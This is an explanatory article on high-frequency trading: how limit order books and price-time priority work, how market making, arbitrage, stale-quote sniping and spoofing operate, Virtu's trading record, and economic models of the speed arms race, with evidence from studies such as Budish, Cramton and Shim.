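# High-Frequency Trading and How Much Lasting Power Machine Speed Buys

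## How electronic markets work and what high-frequency trading is

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading in which a firm buys and sells on its own account, reacts to events within a small fraction of a second, sends very large numbers of orders and usually holds what it buys only briefly. It developed in the American stock market in the 2000s, as exchanges replaced trading floors with computers, and spread to other markets that had made the same change, such as futures and currencies. Some firms, such as Virtu and Jump Trading, do little else, and some banks and hedge funds have desks that do it. A thousandth of a second can be worth money to these traders because of how an exchange decides who trades with whom.

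### A small order book

Most electronic exchanges keep a limit order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) cites a 2009 estimate that more than half of the world's financial markets used one. Suppose the book for one company's shares holds five orders.

| Trader | Wants to | Shares | Price | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
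| Erik | sell | 300 | $10.03 | 9:59:55 |
| Dev | sell | 200 | $10.02 | 10:00:03 |
| Carla | sell | 100 | $10.02 | 10:00:01 |
| Ana | buy | 100 | $10.00 | 10:00:02 |
| Ben | buy | 400 | $9.99 | 9:59:58 |

All five are limit orders. *Limit Order Books* (2010), a review of research on such markets, defines a limit order as a commitment to trade up to a given number of units at a given price or better. The highest price any buyer offers (the bid) is $10.00, and the lowest any seller asks (the ask) is $10.02. The two-cent gap between them is the bid-ask spread, and the halfway point, $10.01, is the mid price. The exchange lets prices move only in steps of one tick, which is one cent here.

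Fay sends a limit order to buy 200 shares at $10.00. No seller accepts that price, so her order waits. It ranks behind Ana's order, which offers the same price but arrived earlier, and ahead of Ben's, which arrived before both but offers a cent less. This rule, called price-time priority, ranks orders by best price and then by earliest arrival. Eurex's *T7 Release 10.1 Market Model Xetra* sets out the same rule for Xetra, the main German share-trading system, except for trading at the closing price, where only time counts. The exchange operator Aquis adds order size as a third criterion, according to its *Lit continuous trading*.

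Gus doesn't want to wait, so he sends a market order to buy 150 shares, which tells the exchange to trade at once at the best available price. The exchange gives him Carla's 100 shares and then 50 of Dev's 200, all at $10.02. Erik's order has been in the book the longest, but he sells nothing because his price is a cent worse. Gus has paid one cent a share above the mid price to trade immediately. Fay avoids that extra cent by waiting, but she may never get her shares.

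Dev then cancels his remaining 150 shares. The best ask is now Erik's $10.03, so the spread has widened to three cents and the mid price has risen by half a cent, although nobody traded. Cancellations like his are routine. Angel, Harris and Spatt reported in *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* (2010) that by the end of 2009, traders on NASDAQ, the more automated of the two big American exchanges, were cancelling over 30 orders for every one executed, up from fewer than 10 at the start of 2002.

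Finally, suppose the company wins a large contract, and everyone watching agrees that a share is now worth about $10.10. Traders have to update the book themselves by canceling old orders and sending new ones. Until Erik cancels his offer at $10.03, it is a stale quote, and whoever buys from him before his cancellation arrives gains about seven cents a share.

Exchanges took this design over from the era of human trading. But Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) point out in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* that computers apply time priority much more literally than people did. Two brokers who shouted in the same second on a trading floor had, for practical purposes, shouted together. A computer that processes messages one at a time always puts one of them first, even if the gap is a few millionths of a second. Because the rule rewards the earlier arrival however small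 the margin, what matters is how a firm's speed ranks among its rivals', and a firm that doubles its speed gains no places in the queue if all its rivals do the same.

### Market makers, latency and the scale of time

A market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. If a firm posts a bid of $10.00 and an ask of $10.02, then buys from one trader and sells the same number of shares to another, it makes two cents a share and ends up holding no shares.

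The main danger for a market maker is adverse selection, or trading with someone better informed. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces the standard account to a 1985 model by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, in which a dealer can't tell informed customers from the rest and sets a spread wide enough to cover the losses from trading with the informed ones. Suppose one incoming trader in ten knows the price is about to move by 15 cents, and the other nine just want to trade. Write *h* for half the spread, in cents. The market maker gains *h* a share from each of the nine and loses 15 − *h* to the tenth, so she breaks even when 9*h* = 15 − *h*. That gives *h* = 1.5, a spread of three cents. If two traders in ten are informed, the spread has to be six cents.

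A market maker loses money on a stale quote in much the same way, except that the other trader was only quicker and had no secret information. Faster machines could therefore make trading cheaper or more expensive, as Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2007) explain in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* A limit order gives everyone else a free option to trade at that price. Algorithms let the order's owner watch the market with less effort and withdraw the order in time, which should narrow spreads. They also let other traders find and pick off badly priced orders, which should widen spreads. Both sides may then spend heavily on better algorithms just to keep up with each other.

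Latency is the delay between an event and a trader's response reaching the exchange. Part of it is computing time, and part is the time signals take to travel. To shorten the distance, exchanges rent out space in their data centres for customers' computers, close to the machine that matches orders. This is called co-location. By 2010, some American exchanges had average response times below one millisecond, according to *Concept release on equity market structure* (2010), a review by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock market.

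The units are hard to picture, so the last column of the table below stretches a human reaction to a full day and the other intervals in proportion.

| Interval | In seconds | Distance light covers | If a human reaction took a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reaction to a simple signal | about 0.25 | 75,000 km | one day |
| Millisecond | 0.001 | 300 km | about six minutes |
| Microsecond | 0.000001 | 300 m | a third of a second |
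| Nanosecond | 0.000000001 | 30 cm | a third of a millisecond |

Around 2011 firms commonly measured their race in milliseconds. By 2021, Aquilina and colleagues write, they measured it in microseconds and even nanoseconds. At these speeds, distance from the exchange matters. A firm whose computers are one kilometre away is more than three microseconds late because of the distance alone.

### From floors to computers

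Into the early 2000s, people on trading floors, in pits and at desks still handled the large majority of trades in financial markets. Hendershott and colleagues describe how a pension fund might have bought 30,000 shares of IBM. It could hire a broker on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), who stood at the post where IBM traded and bought a little at a time through the day to avoid driving up the price. A specialist, the exchange's designated dealer in that stock, published the best quotes by hand. By 2007 a program could do the broker's job, and virtually every large brokerage offered its clients a choice of such programs. Algorithms of all kinds, most of them much slower than HFT, by then accounted for roughly a third of American trading volume, up from almost none in the mid-1990s.

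NASDAQ automated early, but the NYSE held on to its floor until October 2006, when it began to offer fully automated access to its quotes. Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, had pushed it to do so. Before then, electronic markets had to respect a better price quoted on the floor even when a person had to respond before anyone could trade on it. The new regulation protected only quotes that traders could trade on automatically.

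The effect on the NYSE was large. Its share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009, according to the SEC. Over the same period, its average time to execute a small order that could trade at once fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7. Across all venues, the number of daily trades in those stocks rose more than sevenfold, from 2.9 million to 22.1 million, while the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268.

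Trading also became cheaper, though only partly because of speed. Angel and colleagues, in a paper commissioned by the electronic market maker Knight Capital, attribute dramatic savings to two rule changes. In 1997, new order-handling rules required dealers to display any customer order priced better than their own quotes. In 2001, American exchanges finished moving to decimal prices, and the tick, which had been an eighth of a dollar and then a sixteenth, became one cent. With a tick of an eighth, the spread in the book above could not have been narrower than 12.5 cents. By the end of the decade, the spread on many heavily traded stocks was a penny or two.

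The best test of the effect of automation itself comes from Hendershott and colleagues. In early 2003 the NYSE replaced the specialist's manual quotes with automatic ones, a few stocks at a time, so the researchers could compare stocks that had switched with those that had not yet switched. Spreads narrowed for large companies. The researchers found no significant effect for small ones, though their test was weaker there. To their surprise, the revenue of those who supplied the quotes rose. They attributed this to the best algorithms having few competitors at first, since new ones take time and money to build.

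Aquilina and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. That was before the speed race reached microseconds, so the fall is good evidence for the benefits of automation and smaller ticks, but rather weak evidence for the benefits of saving the last few microseconds. Costs may also have fallen by less than spreads suggest. *Equity trading costs have fallen less than commonly thought* uses American and Norwegian data to argue that average spreads dropped largely because traders now split their orders into small pieces. Measures that depend less on trade size show a more modest improvement.

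### What counts as high-frequency trading

HFT has no settled definition. In 2010 the SEC called the term "not yet clearly defined" and listed traits usually associated with it: very fast programs, co-location and direct data feeds, positions held for very short periods, many orders cancelled soon after submission, and little or no position kept overnight. It declined to turn the list into a definition. One firm may run several strategies at once, only some of which fit the description, and the SEC thought it more useful to ask about particular strategies and tools. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) still found no precise legal or regulatory definition in the United States.

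The European Union does have a legal definition of high-frequency trading. MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, sets three conditions, which the EU's securities regulator lays out in its review of algorithmic trading (ESMA 2021). The firm must use infrastructure meant to reduce latency, such as co-location. Its system must handle individual orders without human intervention. It must also send, on average, at least two messages (orders, quotes or cancellations) a second in a single instrument, or four a second across all instruments on a trading venue. Two a second comes to about 61,000 over a trading day of eight and a half hours, but the threshold is not especially high. In late 2005 the average large NYSE stock already drew about 250 electronic messages a minute from all traders together, or roughly four a second. Some of the firms and exchanges that ESMA consulted said that HFT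 firms and other algorithmic traders were becoming harder to tell apart.

Estimates of HFT's share of the market depend on how HFT is defined. ESMA's first study, summarised by the law firm CMS (2014), covered 100 European stocks in May 2013 and found that HFT made up 24% to 43% of the value traded, depending on the method. Australia's regulator put HFT at 27% of turnover, as InvestorDaily reported in *ASIC reports on HFT and dark liquidity* (2015). American estimates around 2010 varied widely but were typically 50% or higher.

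HFT accounted for about 60% of share trading volume, according to the best recent official figure, which ESMA based on 2018 and 2019 data from 52 trading venues in 24 European countries. The difference between this figure and the 2013 range does not show that HFT doubled, because the legal definition and the sample both changed in between.

The figure is also several years old, and it covers only trading on organised venues, whose central order books handle a shrinking share of trading. Continuous trading in a public order book on Europe's regulated markets, the traditional exchanges, fell from 35% of share turnover in 2022 to 27% in 2025, according to ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026). Much of that share moved to auctions and to trades that investment firms make directly with their own clients. In the United States, 50.6% of share volume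 traded away from the exchanges in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). The 60% figure for venue trading therefore may not hold for all trading, and HFT firms can also be active off the exchanges.

Trading volume is a poor guide to what anyone gained. Machines could take over most of the trading while the firms that own them compete their profits away. Speed could be very profitable for a few years, and the money could still end up with different firms from the ones that first earned it. Whether speed was profitable, whether the same firms kept the gain, and whether machines as a class displaced people are separate questions with different evidence. Together they bear on whether speed brought only profit or also lasting power, which means an advantage that survives once rivals are just as fast and that its owner can use beyond the trades that earned it.

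## The strategies, as people ran them and as machines run them

High-frequency traders mostly use strategies that people used before computers did, and some people have traded both ways. Vincent Viola started in the early 1980s in the oil futures pit of the New York Mercantile Exchange, where he jostled and shouted his orders. In 2008 he founded Virtu, whose computers now do that work, according to Bloomberg's *Virtu Never Loses (Well, Almost Never)*.

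### Market making

On the floor of the NYSE, the specialist ran the auction in a stock, matched customers' orders with each other, and used his firm's money to buy or sell when nobody else would. He had a conflict of interest because he handled customers' orders while also trading for himself. According to The New York Sun's *Fifteen Traders Charged With Improper Trading*, federal authorities alleged that between 1999 and mid-2003, specialists at five firms put their firms' orders ahead of their customers', taking a little each time.

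NASDAQ dealers had a different advantage. Prices there generally moved in eighths of a dollar, but the SEC (1996) found that for most of the larger stocks, dealers by convention quoted only in quarters. This kept the spread from falling below 25 cents, and other dealers sometimes harassed those who broke the convention. The same dealers offered the in-between prices on Instinet, a private electronic system that ordinary investors couldn't use.

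So human market makers earned part of their income from their position and their understandings with each other. An automated market maker on an open exchange has to attract trades with its price and its place in the queue. The law professors Rauterberg and Mahoney describe how firms of this kind replaced market makers who updated their quotes by hand. Menkveld's *High Frequency Trading and the New-Market Makers* follows one such firm. In 80% of its trades, another trader accepted a quote the firm had already posted. On an average trade it earned €1.55 from the spread and lost €0.68 on the position it was left holding, for a net gain of €0.87. Bid-ask spreads halved around the time the firm arrived, though a new trading venue grew quickly in the same period and may have caused part of the drop.

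Speed helps a market maker withdraw stale quotes in time. It also lets the market maker hedge sooner, by selling something similar to what it has just bought. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2017), Baron, Brogaard and colleagues studied 16 HFT firms trading 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014, and found that the fastest firms kept more of the spread when others traded against their quotes.

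### Arbitrage between linked prices

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing, or a close equivalent, where it costs more. In the early nineteenth century, the main obstacle was how slowly news of prices traveled. Steamships took more than a week to carry London prices to New York. After a lasting transatlantic telegraph cable was completed in 1866, a broker with a partner on the other side could compare the two markets and trade in both on the same day.

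Machines apply the idea to many more pairs and baskets of prices. Suppose one share of a fund represents one share each of two companies, and the best bids for those are $40.00 and $60.00. If somebody offers the fund at $99.97, a trader can buy it, sell the two shares for $100.00 and lock in three cents before fees. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to complete three trades in three order books before any of the prices changes, and a trader who completes only two is left with a bet on the third. Speed reduces that risk and also decides which of the many firms that spot the gap gets the three cents.

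In practice, arbitrage and market making overlap. In one of its strategies, Virtu quotes prices for a fund and, when somebody trades, hedges in the basket of shares the fund holds. Baron and colleagues found the same overlap in Sweden. In the second after the price of index futures moved, the fastest firms were more likely than other HFT firms to buy or sell individual shares in the same direction, and less likely to have an outdated quote that others could trade against.

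### Taking stale quotes

In the 1990s, day traders took stale quotes by hand through the Small Order Execution System (SOES), which NASDAQ had built for small investors. SOES automatically filled small orders at the best price any dealer displayed. Dealers had to take part, and NASDAQ required them to trade at the size they displayed, according to the GAO (1998), the audit office of the US Congress. The day traders became known as SOES bandits.

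Suppose every dealer in a stock offers to buy at $20 and sell at $20¼. Good news arrives, and all but one of them raise both prices by a quarter. A bandit watching the screen buys 1,000 shares from the slow dealer at $20¼. He would earn nothing by selling them to the other dealers, whose new bid is also $20¼. So he offers the shares on Instinet at $20⅜, below the other dealers' new selling price of $20½, and makes $125 if somebody buys them.

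Harris and Schultz (1998), in *The trading profits of SOES bandits*, confirm the main steps. The bandits usually bought or sold before most dealers had updated their quotes, then closed the position at a good price on Instinet or a similar system. Their average profit per trade was small, but they traded dozens or hundreds of times a week. They only had to react sooner than the dealers, and Harris and Schultz thought it noteworthy that they made money from professionals who knew more than they did.

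Traders soon began using software too. According to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR, the SEC accused the brokerage Datek Securities of combining SOES with its own day-trading program to make millions of trades for itself, which the rules then forbade. The SEC alleged that Datek made tens of millions of dollars in profit this way.

A later machine version exploited the delay in the public price feed. American exchanges send their quotes to central processors, which work out the best bid and ask across all exchanges and publish them. A firm that takes data directly from each exchange can work out the same prices sooner and trade with people who rely on the public ones. Fortune's *Make $377,000 trading Apple in one day* (2013) describes how the economist Terrence Hendershott could have done this in Apple's shares every couple of seconds throughout the day with a reasonably good algorithm.

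That calculation estimated what was possible, but the effect on actual trades was much smaller. Bartlett and McCrary (2023) examined $3.7 trillion of American trades from August 2015 to June 2016. The public feed ran about 1.1 milliseconds behind, but for 97% of the trades priced from it, the public price was the same as the up-to-date one. The total gross profit from the delay was $14.4 million, or about $4 for every million dollars traded. Their result covers only the slow public feed. Even when all firms have the fast data, they race each other to trade against stale quotes, often while the machine that posted the quote is trying to cancel it.

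### News and other people's orders

A human trader needs at least a few seconds to read a government's monthly jobs figure, compare it with the forecast, decide what to do and send an order. A program that receives the figure as data can make the same comparison and trade within a thousandth of a second. It can react this fast only if somebody has decided in advance what the news will mean, for example that a figure well above the forecast is bad for bonds. A court ruling or a surprise resignation takes more interpretation, so a head start of microseconds is worth less.

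Traders also learn from other people's trading. Pit traders watched who was buying and how anxious they looked, and tried to guess what would come next. A program can instead follow every order, trade and cancellation. It can also test the market with small orders. Baron and colleagues cite evidence that some HFT firms do this and, when one of those orders executes, trade on that information before the public feed reports the execution.

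### Spoofing

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade on them, to mislead others about supply or demand. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned it by name in American futures markets. Market makers also cancel most of their orders, so the offence depends on the trader's intent.

Spoofing doesn't require a fast machine. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SEC Issues Charge New York Firm for Spoofing* (2015) describes a former NYSE specialist who placed large orders before the exchange opened at 9:30, which often moved the price. He then traded in the opposite direction on exchanges that opened earlier, and cancelled the first orders before 9:30. This brought in about $525,000 over a year. People at large banks spoofed too. In 2020 an American regulator ordered JPMorgan Chase to pay $920.2 million after traders on its metals and Treasury desks had placed hundreds of thousands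 of spoof orders over at least eight years.

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, automated spoofing in 2011. His program placed a small sell order that he wanted to fill, then several large buy orders at rising prices. Others saw what looked like strong demand and bought from him, and the program then cancelled the large orders. He made almost $1.6 million before he was caught, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Navinder Sarao, whom American authorities linked to the 2010 flash crash, spoofed with commercial trading software that he had modified.

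Speed makes spoofing safer for the spoofer. While a false order is in the book, somebody may trade against it and leave him with a large position he didn't want. A program can keep the order there for only a very short time. Automation also supplied new victims. According to Britain's regulator, the losers from Coscia's trades in London were mainly HFT firms and others with automated systems.

### How a small edge becomes a steady income

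Most of the legal trades earn almost nothing individually. Bloomberg describes a series of 23 trades in gold funds and futures that made Virtu $36 in total. Douglas Cifu, Virtu's chief executive, has said that 51 to 52% of its trades make money. He credits the firm's daily profits to the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent results settles close to its expected value (Mamudi and Picker, 2015).

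Suppose each trade wins or loses one dollar, 51.5% of trades win, and no trade's result affects another's. The expected profit from *n* trades is then 0.515*n* − 0.485*n*, or 0.03*n* dollars. The standard deviation, which measures how far the actual profit typically is from the expected profit, is very close to √*n* dollars. Making a hundred times as many trades therefore multiplies the expected profit by 100 but the standard deviation by only 10.

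| Trades in a day | Expected profit | Standard deviation | Chance of a losing day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3 | $10 | about 38% |
| 1,000 | $30 | $32 | about 17% |
| 10,000 | $300 | $100 | about 0.13% |
| 1,000,000 | $30,000 | $1,000 | practically none |

Baron and colleagues found that the fastest firms won more trades rather than better ones, and in this model more trades are enough to make an unreliable income steady.

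Virtu's trading record does not fit the model, and both of the model's assumptions are wrong for the firm. The prospectus Virtu filed in March 2014 reported one losing day in 1,238, and a later version, Virtu Financial's *Amendment No. 4* (2015), reported one in 1,485. The model predicts between one and two losing days in 1,238 for a firm making 10,000 trades a day. But Virtu was making millions of trades a day, and at that rate the model predicts no losing days at all.

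Virtu's average gain and average loss were not the same size. Virtu Financial's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2015) reports an average of 5.3 million trades a day in 2014, with 49% of positions closed at a profit, lower than Cifu's figure. With that record and equal gains and losses, a firm would have lost money every day. Virtu didn't have a single losing day in 2014, so its average gain must have been bigger than its average loss, by about 4% if all the other positions lost money. A difference in size can also work against a trader. At a win rate of 51.5%, losses that are on average about 6% bigger than the gains wipe out the whole edge.

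Its trades were not independent either. If 10,000 trades come in 100 groups that each win or lose together, the trader has in effect made only 100 bets, and the chance of a losing day is back to 38%. Virtu Financial's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014) sorts 1,278 days by trading income, which allows a rough estimate of how many separate bets its trades amounted to. Average daily income was about $1.5 million and the standard deviation was about $0.5 million, a ratio of three to one. In the model, 10,000 independent trades give that ratio. Virtu was making about 3.2 million trades a day early in 2014, so its income varied as if only a small fraction of them were separate bets. The estimate of 10,000 is probably too low, because some of the variation came from the difference between busy and quiet days, which had little to do with luck.

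The losing day doesn't look like ordinary bad luck. Virtu made at least half a million dollars on every other day in that record. Bloomberg reported that Virtu had missed a special dividend on a stock that day, which threw off its model and lost it a seven-figure sum. Making more trades doesn't protect a firm from an error that affects many of them at once. Cifu has also admitted that Virtu sometimes loses tens of millions of dollars in the course of a day, according to MoneyShow's second-hand account of a podcast interview.

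### How ordinary the strategies were

Cifu calls it a misconception that Virtu has a secret algorithm, and credits its scale and efficiency instead. He had reason to play down the mystery, since Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys* (2014) had just made the industry look sinister. But Virtu also stated in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal liability, that it did not trade on predictions of where prices were heading. The claim that the strategies were ordinary seems about right for market making, arbitrage, stale quotes and scheduled news, as far as why the trades make money. Trading against a stale quote, for example, makes money for the same reason it did for the SOES bandits.

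Other parts of the business did need new ideas. Pit traders guessed at order flow, but predicting it from millions of messages is a statistical problem they never faced. They also never had to work out when to join an electronic queue, how much a place near the front is worth, or when to give it up. Cutting reaction times to microseconds took specialised hardware and network design, which is engineering rather than trading. Firms didn't compete on speed alone, either. Baron and colleagues found that only about half of the HFT firms in their study reacted at close to the fastest speeds, and suggest that the rest may have used their computers to make better sense of news and order flow.

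Controlling the machines was also a new problem. Virtu's system freezes any strategy whose revenue goes above or below preset limits, since an unexpected profit can also mean that something is broken. Another program, the Watcher, gives a spoken warning on the trading floor when an exchange takes more than a few seconds to confirm a cancellation. With controls like these, Virtu's 148 employees could quote prices in more than 11,000 instruments on more than 225 markets, which the firm could not have achieved by hiring quicker pit traders.

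## How being first turns into profit

The SOES bandits made money because some dealers were slow to react to news. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013, final version 2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim explain how firms can still profit when all of them have fast machines and get the news at the same moment. Economists normally expect firms with the same information to compete the profit away. According to the paper, it persists because exchanges handle messages one at a time.

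### A race for one quote

Their model has one security, which trades in a limit order book, and one public signal of its value. The signal could be the price of a nearly identical security on another exchange. Investors arrive at random, have no special information and each want to buy or sell one unit immediately. Trading firms are always present and try to buy below the security's value or sell above it.

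Budish and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that favour cheap trading. The signal gives the security's exact value, and a firm can always sell its holdings at that value without cost. Firms don't mind risk, and nobody has private information. Market makers therefore face none of the usual costs, and competition should push the bid-ask spread to zero.

Suppose the value is $100.00 and one of six firms is quoting a bid of $99.90 and an ask of $100.10. The signal then jumps to $101.00. All six firms see the jump at the same instant, and their machines are equally fast. The quoting firm sends a message to cancel its ask, while each of the other five sends an order to buy at $100.10. The messages arrive almost together, but the exchange has to process one first, and which one is a matter of luck.

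The owner cancels in time one time in six. The other five times, a rival buys for $100.10 something worth $101.00, and the owner loses the 90 cents that the rival gains. With *N* firms, the owner loses the race with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 50% for two firms and 90% for ten. The owner is as fast and as well informed as any one rival, but it has to beat all of them. Buying a faster machine doesn't improve its odds if the snipers buy one too.

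### Two conditions

Any of the firms can quote or snipe. A firm that quotes earns half the spread from every investor and loses money in (*N* − 1)/*N* of the jumps. Each sniper wins 1/*N* of them. If one role paid better, firms would switch to it, so in equilibrium the two must pay the same. The two fractions add up to one, so *N* drops out of the equation and leaves a break-even condition:

λ_invest · s/2 = λ_jump · E[max(J − s/2, 0)]

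Staying fast also costs money, and new firms keep entering the business until their shares of the prize only just cover that cost. This gives an entry condition:

λ_invest · s/2 = N · c_speed

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ_invest | investors arriving per minute | 9 |
| λ_jump | jumps in the signal per minute | 1 |
| J | size of a jump | $1.00 |
| c_speed | what each firm pays per minute to be as fast as the fastest | $0.15 |
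| s/2 | half the bid-ask spread | $0.10 (from the break-even condition) |
| N | number of fast firms | 6 (from the entry condition) |

E[max(J − s/2, 0)] is the average gain from taking a quote after a jump. If the jump J is bigger than half the spread s, the gain is J − s/2. A smaller jump yields no gain, because nobody would pay $100.10 for something that has risen only to $100.05.

With the example's numbers, the break-even condition becomes 9 × s/2 = 1 × (1 − s/2), so half the spread is 10 cents. Nine investors a minute pay 10 cents each, which makes a prize of 90 cents a minute. Speed costs each firm 15 cents a minute, so the prize supports six firms. Each of the five snipers wins a sixth of the prize, or 15 cents, and spends it all on speed. The quoting firm collects 90 cents from investors, loses 75 cents to the snipers, and spends the remaining 15 cents on speed. All six firms make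 zero profit. In *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, Budish (2023) equates the prize with both the total spending on speed and the cost to investors.

The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of adverse selection, and Budish and colleagues note the similarity to Glosten and Milgrom's model. But their own model has no informed trader. The quote's owner knows that its price is wrong as soon as anyone else does, yet investors still pay as if the owner found out later.

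Sniping also makes the market thin. A sniper takes everything on offer at a stale price, so quoting two units doubles the market maker's loss from a jump but less than doubles the income, because only some investors want two units. If three of the nine investors do, the second unit must break even on its own, with 3 × s/2 = 1 − s/2. Its half-spread is therefore 25 cents, compared with 10 cents for the first unit. Large trades cost more per unit even though no investor knows anything that the market maker doesn't.

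### Why faster machines leave the prize unchanged

Neither condition includes a term for the firms' speed. If all six firms cut their reaction times in half, jumps and investors still arrive as often as before, so the spread stays at 20 cents and the prize at 90 cents a minute. That prize supports three firms if the new machines cost each firm 30 cents a minute instead of 15, and twelve if they cost 7.5 cents. In every case, the firms spend a total of 90 cents a minute, which investors pay.

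More frequent news does increase the prize. With two jumps a minute instead of one, half the spread rises to about 18 cents and the prize to about $1.64.

Firms keep paying for speed that brings them nothing as a group. Budish and colleagues compare their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had all chosen differently. The table shows what one firm would earn per minute, after paying for speed, if only four firms had entered so far and they held the spread at 20 cents.

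| | The other three stay slow | The other three buy speed |
|---|---|---|
| This firm stays slow | 22.5 cents | 0 |
| This firm buys speed | 75 cents | 7.5 cents |

A firm wins every race, whether it is sniping or canceling, if it alone buys speed, and loses every race if it alone stays slow. Each firm therefore earns more by buying speed, whether or not the others do. All four buy it and earn 7.5 cents each, instead of the 22.5 cents each would have earned if none had. That profit attracts two more firms, and their entry reduces it to zero.

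An agreement among the firms to stop spending on speed would not help investors, however. The four firms would still race each other on slower machines, and the cost of speed doesn't appear in the break-even condition, so the spread would stay at 20 cents. The firms would keep the 90 cents a minute they now spend on speed.

### Futures in Chicago, a fund in New York

Budish and colleagues looked for the profit from being first in two securities that both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and the other is a fund whose shares trade in New York. The two prices move almost perfectly together over a day, an hour or even a minute, but not over very short intervals. In 2011 the median correlation between their movements was about 0.09 over ten milliseconds and below 0.01 over one millisecond, where 1 means they moved in step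 and 0 means their movements were unrelated.

This happens because each security has its own order book and light needs about four milliseconds to travel between the two cities. During the gap, one price is a public signal of how the other is about to move. At 1:51:39.590 p.m. on August 9, 2011, the futures price had just jumped by about 2.5 index points and the fund's price had not yet moved. A trader who was quick enough could buy the fund, sell the futures and keep the difference.

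Opportunities like this came up about a thousand times a day and were worth about $75 million a year in total, or roughly $300 each. From 2005 to 2011, as firms spent heavily on speed, the median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit for a firm that arrived in time stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility, as expected under the model, in which the prize depends on how often prices jump.

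Even in 2005, the typical opportunity in this trade ended before a human could have reacted. Machines had already displaced people, so later gains in speed only determined which machine captured the opportunity.

The figures are good evidence that the prize lasted, at least in this trade and up to 2011, but weaker evidence for the rest of the model. They show what the opportunities were worth, but not who took them or what the winners had spent, so they don't test the claim that entry uses up the profit. Budish and colleagues also suggest that all similar trades together were worth billions of dollars a year, but they call this a back-of-the-envelope extrapolation. Races were still common in London in 2015, when Aquilina and colleagues measured them directly.

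In *Do High Frequency Traders Need to be Regulated?*, Chordia, Green and Kottimukkalur (2015) found a different result when they studied economic announcements. Prices of index funds and futures responded within a tenth of a second, but the profits from trading quickly on the surprise were fairly small and had declined in recent years. Trades also became less informative, which suggests that market makers were moving their quotes in response to the news itself instead of waiting to see who bought. One possible reason for the difference is that everyone knows when a scheduled figure is due and can prepare for it, whereas a jump in the futures price comes without warning.

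### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that all the firms in the race are equally fast and that anyone can join by paying the same fee. Real firms are unequal, and that affects who gets the money. In the example, a firm with a lead that nobody else can match would take the whole 90 cents a minute and keep 75 after paying for its speed. So the zero profit describes what happens after rivals catch up, and the model doesn't determine how long that takes.

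Another simplification leaves out a possible benefit of speed, which matters in judging whether speed is wasteful. The model assumes that market makers don't mind risk and can always sell what they hold at its full value. Real market makers buy from one investor and may have to wait for another who wants to buy, and the price can move in the meantime. If faster machines reduce this risk, market makers can charge less for taking it.

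*Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* contrasts the arms-race models with one by Boyan Jovanovic and Albert Menkveld that does include a benefit.

A market maker who can keep quotes up to date is more willing to buy from a seller now and look for a buyer later.

 

Researchers cannot fully tally the gains and losses to society, as *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) acknowledges, so the dispute is about narrower measures such as spreads.

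### When speed helps investors

Menkveld and Zoican (2017), in *Need for Speed?*, built a model in which absolute speed matters. A message takes a short time, δ, to pass through the exchange's systems, and other things can happen in the meantime. Fast traders choose between making a market and sniping, and they dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. A shorter δ lets the market maker correct its quotes sooner, which lowers its risk and narrows the spread. But it also leaves less time for an ordinary investor to reach the quote before the snipers do, so the market maker trades with snipers more often, which widens the spread. The net effect depends on how often news arrives relative to ordinary investors, and on how much the fast traders dislike losses.

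Both effects shrink as δ falls. If nine investors arrive per minute, the chance that one arrives within δ is about one in seven when δ is a second and about one in 6,700 when it is a millisecond. If δ falls to zero and the traders don't mind risk, the profit equations of Menkveld and Zoican reduce to the break-even condition of Budish and colleagues. The two models therefore differ a good deal on the effect of going from seconds to milliseconds, but they nearly agree on the effect of going from milliseconds to microseconds, unless news arrives thousands of times a second.

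A speed upgrade at the Stockholm exchange provides some evidence that investors can benefit from faster trading. In September 2012 the exchange let its co-location customers pay extra for a faster connection. Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues (2015), in *Trading Fast and Slow*, found that mainly market makers bought it. Afterwards, the average spread on a trade of 500,000 Swedish kronor fell from 420 kronor to 412, or about 2%. The trade size the market could absorb without a change in price rose by 8%, from 761,000 kronor to 822,000. Trading conditions improved even for firms without co-location.

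The upgraded firms lost less often to better-informed traders, but most of the improvement came from how they handled their holdings. A market maker that has bought a lot of shares usually lowers its bid to avoid buying more, and so stops competing for the next seller. After the upgrade, the fastest firms could stay at the best prices on both sides even with large holdings. The model of Budish and colleagues rules out this benefit by assumption.

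Still, the gain was small, and it came from an upgrade that mainly market makers bought. They became faster while most snipers did not, so spreads should narrow under either model. The result is weaker evidence of what happens when both sides upgrade.

Other models suggest that the benefit may be missing when investors need it most. Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam (2017), in *High Frequency Market Making*, modelled a fast market maker that competes with a slower, traditional one and dislikes holding large positions. The faster it can revise its quotes, the more it offers to trade, but it offers less once volatility rises beyond a certain level. It also tries to predict when an impatient customer will arrive and widens its quotes in response, much as airlines charge business travellers more. Competition from other fast firms narrows spreads and limits this practice.

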